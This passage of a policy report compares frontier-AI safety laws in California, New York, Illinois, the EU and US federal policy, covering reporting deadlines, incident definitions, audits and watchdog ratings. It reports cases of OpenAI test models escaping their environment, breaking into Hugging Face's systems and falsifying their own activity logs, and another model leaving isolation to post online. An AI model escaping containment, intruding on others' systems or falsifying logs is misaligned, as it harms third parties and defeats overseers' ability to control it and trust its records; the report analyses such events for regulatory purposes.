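| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state |
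| At least once a year | Review the framework and update it if appropriate | Large developers | The public, but only if the framework changes |

The basic transparency report covers only the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card, which most of them would have published anyway.

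The law defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Some of the deadlines are less strict than they look. A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. It instead sends the state a confidential summary every three months, unless it chooses another "reasonable" schedule and notifies the state in writing. A developer could therefore report every six months if that is reasonable, a term the statute doesn't define.

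The 30-day rule also allows a company to rely on a change before publishing it. The company could apparently loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser threshold on 10 March, and publish the change with its reasons on 31 March. A voluntary pledge could easily improve on this by requiring the company to publish the change first.

A large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so a single fine would hardly deter even the smallest company in this group. Penalties for several violations could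 add up, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. It sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that neglect their reporting duties.

Much of what the state receives is confidential, so employees may be the only people who can tell that a report is wrong. SB 53 bans retaliation against those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who found a hidden problem would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

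SB 53 also sets deadlines for the state. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both will publish only anonymised, combined information. The Department of Technology's first yearly review of the law's definitions is due by the same date.

### Enforcing a promise the company wrote itself

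Compared with the 2023 White House commitments, SB 53 adds deadlines, a party that can sue and penalties for violations, but it doesn't define how much safety is enough. A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The legislature set no risk threshold itself and required no particular safeguard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers would have to disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could probably meet the outside assessment requirement by explaining that it doesn't use outside assessors.

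*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom had convened, recommended "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 53, presented it as a way to codify the voluntary commitments companies had already made. When xAI missed its own deadline in 2025, the Midas Project could only embarrass the company. Since January 2026, the Attorney General has been able to sue a large developer that departs from its framework.

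Because the statute doesn't prescribe specific safety methods, a company can replace a test that becomes useless and publish the reason. This is much easier than persuading a legislature to amend a law.

However, the law is hardest on the companies that make the clearest promises. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model whose filters block fewer than 97% of attacks, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both release models that block 95%, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording. Stelling and colleagues had already found companies loosening their frameworks in 2025, when the only penalty for breaking one was bad publicity.

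### What legislators removed from the bill

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further. Mission Local reports that it would have required frontier companies to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a way to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 is open to the same objection, because its coverage also depends on the amount of computation used in training.

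In July 2025, after the expert report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Later changes weakened the bill in several respects before Newsom signed it in September.

| Subject | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
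| Emergency shutdown | Developer discloses whether it can shut a model down | No such disclosure |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney General could make rules | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

Losing the audits probably matters most in the long run, because without them nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows its framework. It made no difference in 2026, when the first audit would still have been four years away. Losing the rule-making power, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes, could matter sooner. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the legislature will have to pass another law to cover them.

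Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and that may have required a weaker one.

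### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

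OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and its internal experts.

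Both parts of this defence are open to challenge. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model.

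That last argument seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on which reading of the framework is right. The statute excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's explanation in the safety report might itself have changed the framework. If it narrowed the duty, the company owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, but it owed nothing more if it only explained what the framework had always meant. Anthropic made a similar distinction in July, when it postponed a deadline in its roadmap and called this a clarification.

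The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because, in his summary, the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

For drafters, the lesson is to write out how conditions combine. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with either of these sentences:

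> We will apply these safeguards to every model with high cyber risk, whether or not it has long-range autonomy.
>
> We will apply these safeguards only to models that have both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy.

The second is a weaker promise, but at least critics could have objected to it before the release.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED called the incident one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own. It looked like the kind of event that an AI safety law should bring to a government's attention.

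But OpenAI didn't have to report it under SB 53. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the event "did not meet the threshold". The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Whether the July event fits |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
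| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind has an exception for tests designed to bring out this behaviour. KQED took the exception to cover OpenAI's evaluation, but the statute can be read differently, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Outside investigators found that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the exception, but would also have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased, and the state evidently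 wasn't persuaded.

Like the injury rates at Texas City, the other three kinds record harm after it has happened. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody died or was hurt. By then, a report within 15 days would be of limited use.

The state's position is defensible. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature hadn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and an office that received thousands of trivial reports might overlook an important one. But an incident can be serious without causing 50 casualties. Process safety engineers deal with this by counting smaller events in separate tiers.

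Even if the event had been reportable, it is unclear when the 15 days would have begun. The statute counts them from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, while Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in July, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A company could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it understands the activity it detected, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly.

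The public learned about the break-in because the two companies chose to disclose it. A report under SB 53 would have gone to the state and could have stayed confidential. A voluntary pledge could cover both gaps:

> We will publish a notice within 15 days of first detecting that one of our models may have entered an outside system without permission. This applies during training, testing and use, whether or not anyone suffers harm. We may withhold details that would help an attacker until the system's owner has secured it. If we don't yet know the cause, we will publish an update every 30 days until we do.

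The company might publish some false alarms, since "may have entered" is a low bar. It could correct these in the next update, and a few unnecessary notices would do less damage than a break-in it investigated privately for two months.

### The attempts to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

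The company proposed counting an incident as serious only if the model's behaviour was capable of getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but perhaps not another escape that OpenAI disclosed a day earlier, in which an unreleased model left its isolated environment and posted on a public website. There is no sign that this escape put anyone's confidential information at risk, but an escape is a useful warning even if what the model does next is harmless.

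OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's new enthusiasm "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. That seems the right response, because the gap OpenAI identified is real even if its motives are mixed.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nobody can test either claim, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. SB 1047's audits might have revealed weak containment before July, but they could also have missed it because they would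 have happened only once a year.

The 2026 legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. Newsom later signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they make California the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither bill requires developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved auditors whom developers can choose to hire, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. If someone later sues the developer, a court can consider the audit. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

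Newsom then revived several ideas he had vetoed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom told agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and reports of a wider range of incidents. The resulting proposals, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would change the design of SB 53 because the state would set baseline safety standards itself. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown.

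Legislators have only begun to turn these recommendations into bills. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a plan to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), quoted earlier as thezvi, expects it to bring SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". A more aggressive bill, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that developers use for AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security. If it passes, the definition of safety spending will matter far more than it did for OpenAI's voluntary 20% pledge.

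California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass. A bill introduced in December 2026 and passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face break-in, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. Companies can't easily loosen a deadline set by statute, but the state would also be slow to fix a bad definition in the law.

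### Objections from industry and Washington

The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, arguing that AI needs one national policy. A developer that must satisfy fifty different laws may spend its time on paperwork instead of safety. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better but endorsed the bill because advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

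SB 53 also limits some of the duplication. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and developers can then follow it instead. This option doesn't extend to safety frameworks or transparency reports. Cities and counties in California can't add their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI now argues that compatible state laws could develop into a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

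Another objection was that the dangers were imaginary. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote in 2024 that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". The events of 2026 have weakened this argument considerably, although the Hugging Face break-in was far from the mass casualties that the bill was meant to prevent. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret their opposition. Khanna's reason was that the federal government should do the regulating, an argument that doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

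The Trump administration wants AI companies to regulate themselves and argues that the United States has to move fast to compete with China. According to Moses, the Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Newsom replies that self-regulation leaves the fox guarding the henhouse. The same objection could be made to SB 53, which lets each company write its own framework, but his November proposals would address it.

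Other critics think SB 53 is too weak. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes California's own expert report as finding that "transparency alone is insufficient". A company could publish every required document on time, fully follow a weak framework and still legally release a dangerous model.

### What the state can learn from the reports

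The best defence of a law that mostly requires paperwork is that governments need the information before they can write better rules. Ziosi, Scott Singer and others make this case in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks while leaving companies to design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise.

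Ziosi and the other authors think much depends on choices that California has yet to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. Since then, one contributor has moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the advice wrong, but it comes partly from people who now work for organisations with duties under the law.

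There is little evidence so far on compliance with SB 53. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The public can check whether a framework or system card exists, but only the state can check whether it has received the internal-risk summaries. Developers can submit these through a portal at Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The statute doesn't give Cal OES the right to inspect the models or tests behind a summary, so verification depends heavily on whistleblowers and lawsuits. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, which may produce more evidence than the reporting system did.

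The office's first annual report could be nearly empty. If every escape and break-in of 2026 fell below the threshold, the report would describe no critical incidents, and readers might conclude that the year had been uneventful. Because so few companies are large frontier developers, it is also hard to keep them anonymous, and the office may have to leave out the details that others could learn from.

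It could still publish, without identifying anyone, how many large developers sent every internal-risk summary on schedule, how many incident reports arrived, and how many of those fell below the threshold. The statute doesn't require these figures, but they would help legislators judge whether companies are complying and whether the threshold is too high.

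## Reporting dates in New York, Illinois, the European Union and US federal policy

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53 but shortened its main deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit. The European Union wrote its own rules, under which companies send most of their documents to a regulator instead of publishing them. The US federal government has no comparable timetable, only a voluntary arrangement for seeing powerful models before release.

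New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the rewritten text. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both states use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

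The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets dates for these duties, and the relevant part is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

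### The dates side by side

The European row gives the Code's dates, with the powers and penalties of the AI Act.

| Rule | Framework due | Review | Model report | Incident deadlines | Regulator's powers | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (for reference) | In force now | Yearly; changes published within 30 days | By release | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; otherwise 15 days | Receives reports; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
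| New York | 1 January 2027 | As in California | By release | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; otherwise 72 hours | Can add reporting duties; Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | By release | As in New York | Receives reports; Attorney General can sue | As in New York | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 2028 for frameworks and audits |
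| EU | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise | By release, then every six months for the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Can demand documents, test models and order fixes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

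Illinois's later framework date matters little in practice, because a large developer probably needs a framework in California already.

New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting or publication duties by regulation. Unlike California's agencies, it could therefore fix a gap in the timetable without waiting for the legislature. A developer that wants to submit its summaries of internal risks on a schedule other than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state.

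The European penalties are much larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, which comes to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can also test a model itself if a company's documents are insufficient. Neither New York nor Illinois gives officials that right. Large fines may be rare, though, since the European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice".

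The EU also covers more models, because it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would affect only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. They wanted regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, which would let the EU correct a bad deadline without amending the AI Act.

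### What starts an incident clock

The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois applies only to critical incidents, and both states use the same four kinds of critical incident as California. OpenAI's models could therefore probably have broken into Hugging Face without triggering the deadline in either state.

The Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The duty applies even if nobody is hurt, and it applies during development as well as after release. A similar break-in by a signatory's model would probably qualify.

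New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than the EU for reporting a death in an incident they cover, but they cover fewer deaths. If a user died after following a chatbot's medical advice, the developer might have to tell the EU's AI Office within ten days, because the Code includes deaths that a model led to indirectly. The death would fit none of the states' four categories of incident.

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which is vague. New York and Illinois improve on this by starting their 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company could still argue about when it knew enough, but it can't wait until it is certain.

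The Code also requires a signatory to update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and to submit a final report within 60 days after that. In New York and Illinois, companies may amend their first report but don't have to.

### Published documents and confidential filings

New York and Illinois follow California in making frameworks and model reports public, while incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to officials. Both states exempt those filings from freedom-of-information requests.

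Under the Code, the AI Office gets much more. A company must give the Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and the full model report by release. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the company supplies an interim version and the Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

The public may get much less, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. European readers could therefore see less than Californians do, even if the European regulator is better informed than any American one.

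This also affects who can notice a missed date. Because xAI had promised to publish its framework, The Midas Project noticed that it was late. If a company missed a six-month update to its model report in Europe, outsiders might never know. The company might also be allowed to skip the update, if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one in less than a month. The Code has no rule for what happens if that release is then delayed.

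### Forecasts of the next risk level

Only the EU's Code calls for companies to predict when they will reach a new level of risk. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions.

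A forecast gives the regulator time to prepare, and it doesn't penalise the company for being wrong. It could also help with the problem in Anthropic's roadmap, where the company announced that it had met a risk threshold before related safety goals were due. A voluntary pledge could tie the safeguards to the forecast:

> Each January we will publish our estimate of when we will first have a model in the next risk tier. We will have the safeguards for that tier ready by the date at which we estimate a 10% chance of having such a model.

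If a company forecast a 10% chance of reaching the tier by June 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2028, its safeguards would be due in June 2027. The company would gain time by forecasting a later date, so it should keep its old forecasts online to let readers see whether its models keep arriving earlier than forecast.

### Auditing the company or testing the model

New York doesn't require outside assessment. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the use of third parties. This is slightly firmer than requiring it to describe its approach, but the developer could probably still answer that it uses none.

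From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor will check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

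The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, however, so a company that hires an auditor in January 2028 might not publish anything until late that year or even 2029. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy. Because the auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework, a company with a weak framework could get an excellent report.

The Code requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model itself. A developer can go without them if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so a developer should expect to give testers access about a month before release.

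Audits in Illinois and evaluations in the EU check for different failures. An auditor might find that a company skipped a test it had promised, while an evaluator might find that the model is dangerous even though the company ran every test. A strong pledge would include both.

### The federal position

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), the order requires officials to set up a classified process to decide which models are covered, and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access. This access can begin up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare.

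If the framework became compulsory, a developer's first deadline would move from release day to as much as a month before release. But the public couldn't check whether a company had met the deadline, because even the decision that a model is covered would be classified.

The US government can also intervene without a timetable, so companies can't plan for such interventions as they would for a published deadline. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

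Congress could change the dates far more. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have made the state deadlines unenforceable without setting national ones.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead proposed national duties in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model. Release would then depend on an event, the company's compliance with the programme, as well as on any reporting date.

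The state reporting dates still apply for now. The president has issued an order aimed at state AI laws, but it doesn't override them by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes. A challenge would need further action by an agency or a court.

### The cost of several clocks, and of one

Suppose a developer learns at noon on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has escaped its control, broken into a factory's computers and injured a worker. The developer must notify New York and two offices in Illinois by noon on 4 March. If the developer has signed the EU's Code and the Code covers the incident, it must report the breach to the AI Office by 6 March. California's deadline is 16 March. If people are still in imminent danger, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on 2 March.

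The developer would therefore have to file at least five reports on one event, some due while staff are still trying to contain it. But New York and Illinois require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. The developer could write one account by 4 March and adapt it for each recipient, adding details for the EU. That is a modest burden for a company with $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents in all three states.

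Lawyers who advise these companies disagree about how fragmented the rules are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The statutes mostly support the second view, since they require nearly identical frameworks and model reports. They differ on incident deadlines and audits, but a company can handle those differences by following the strictest rule.

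The Trump administration and industry groups such as TechNet want one national policy, which would save some of this work. But Congress could choose a weak standard and prevent the states from improving on it. If it had made SB 53 the only permitted standard in late 2025, companies would have 15 days to report most incidents instead of New York's 72 hours, and Illinois couldn't have required audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and her colleagues see California's law as an experiment that can inform federal policy, which is a reason to wait for its results before settling on its dates.

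The states have partly solved the duplication problem themselves. Like California, New York can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one, and the developer then sends the state a copy. Illinois goes further by letting a company satisfy the whole state law by complying with a federal one, but only if the federal law also requires equivalent outside audits. Congress could use the same approach by setting minimum duties and a single reporting form while leaving states free to ask for more. Companies would still have some extra filings, but that burden seems small compared with the benefit of being able to replace a deadline that turns out to be too slow.

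## Checking the reports and responding to a missed target

Most AI safety pledges are voluntary, and few specify who decides whether the company met a target or what happens if it didn't, so by default the company decides both. The alternatives range from an officer inside the company to a regulator that can demand its documents.

| Checker | Example | Evidence available to the checker |
|---|---|---|
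| The company itself | Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under its safety framework | Everything |
| A compliance officer or the board | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's board safety committee | Whatever they ask for |
| An outside reviewer the company chooses | Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whatever the company agrees to share |
| A watchdog | The AI Safety Index; SaferAI's ratings | Public documents and answers to surveys |
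| A regulator with access | The EU's AI Office | Documents it can demand and models it can test |

Who should check a report depends on the pledge. Anyone can see whether a document was published on time, but only someone with access to the logs can confirm that a filter blocked 97% of attacks.

### Checks inside the company

Self-grading is the least independent check, but it can reveal failures that outsiders would never find. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic listed four shortfalls. Two were the late tests and the missing techniques described earlier. The company had also replaced some of the test tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, and in one area it hadn't designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that all four posed minimal risk, which may be right, but nobody outside the company could check. thezvi makes a similar complaint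 about the 2026 policy, under which Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets unclear wording and receives reports of violations. The officer may therefore have to judge their own decisions. To reduce this problem, Anthropic lets staff report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a board member receives any report about the officer's conduct. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such reports.

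Most companies promise less than this. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of twelve frameworks, eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval for every model above a certain capability level. Their rule would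 be easier to check because nobody would have to judge how heavily the decision relied on one argument.

### Outside reviewers the company chooses

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, but wouldn't judge whether its conclusions were right. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

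External reviewers of an Anthropic Risk Report see it with almost no redactions, and assess its evidence, its reasoning and whether the public redactions were justified. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks the reviewers for a public report within 30 days. It can stop them from disclosing confidential information, but not from criticising the company.

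This review is required only if the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic believes has reached its threshold for automated research, and if the redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging the conclusions. Williams and Freund considered these conditions narrow and said that Anthropic would, in the meantime, be "grading its own homework". Anthropic said that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by committing to work with them, and Anthropic has since started giving METR's staff employee-like access.

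Their criticism also came before April 2026, when Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewer. This is an improvement because someone other than the company's executives can now start a review. However, the review can be private, so the public might never learn the findings.

The compulsory rule may soon apply for the first time. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, although it based this claim on future models. If the next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027, covers a model that has reached the threshold and is heavily redacted, Anthropic will have to get the report reviewed. Thirty days may be too short for the review, since the two outside reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report.

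### The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings

Watchdogs can grade a company without its consent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and comes out twice a year. Its Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across all six.

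SaferAI's ratings, which are the scores by Stelling and colleagues described earlier, cover only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 individual scores. The table shows both results for the nine companies in the index.

| Company | Index grade, Summer 2026 | Answered the index's survey | SaferAI's framework score |
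|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Yes | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | No framework |

SaferAI's scores are from an earlier date, and Anthropic's is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

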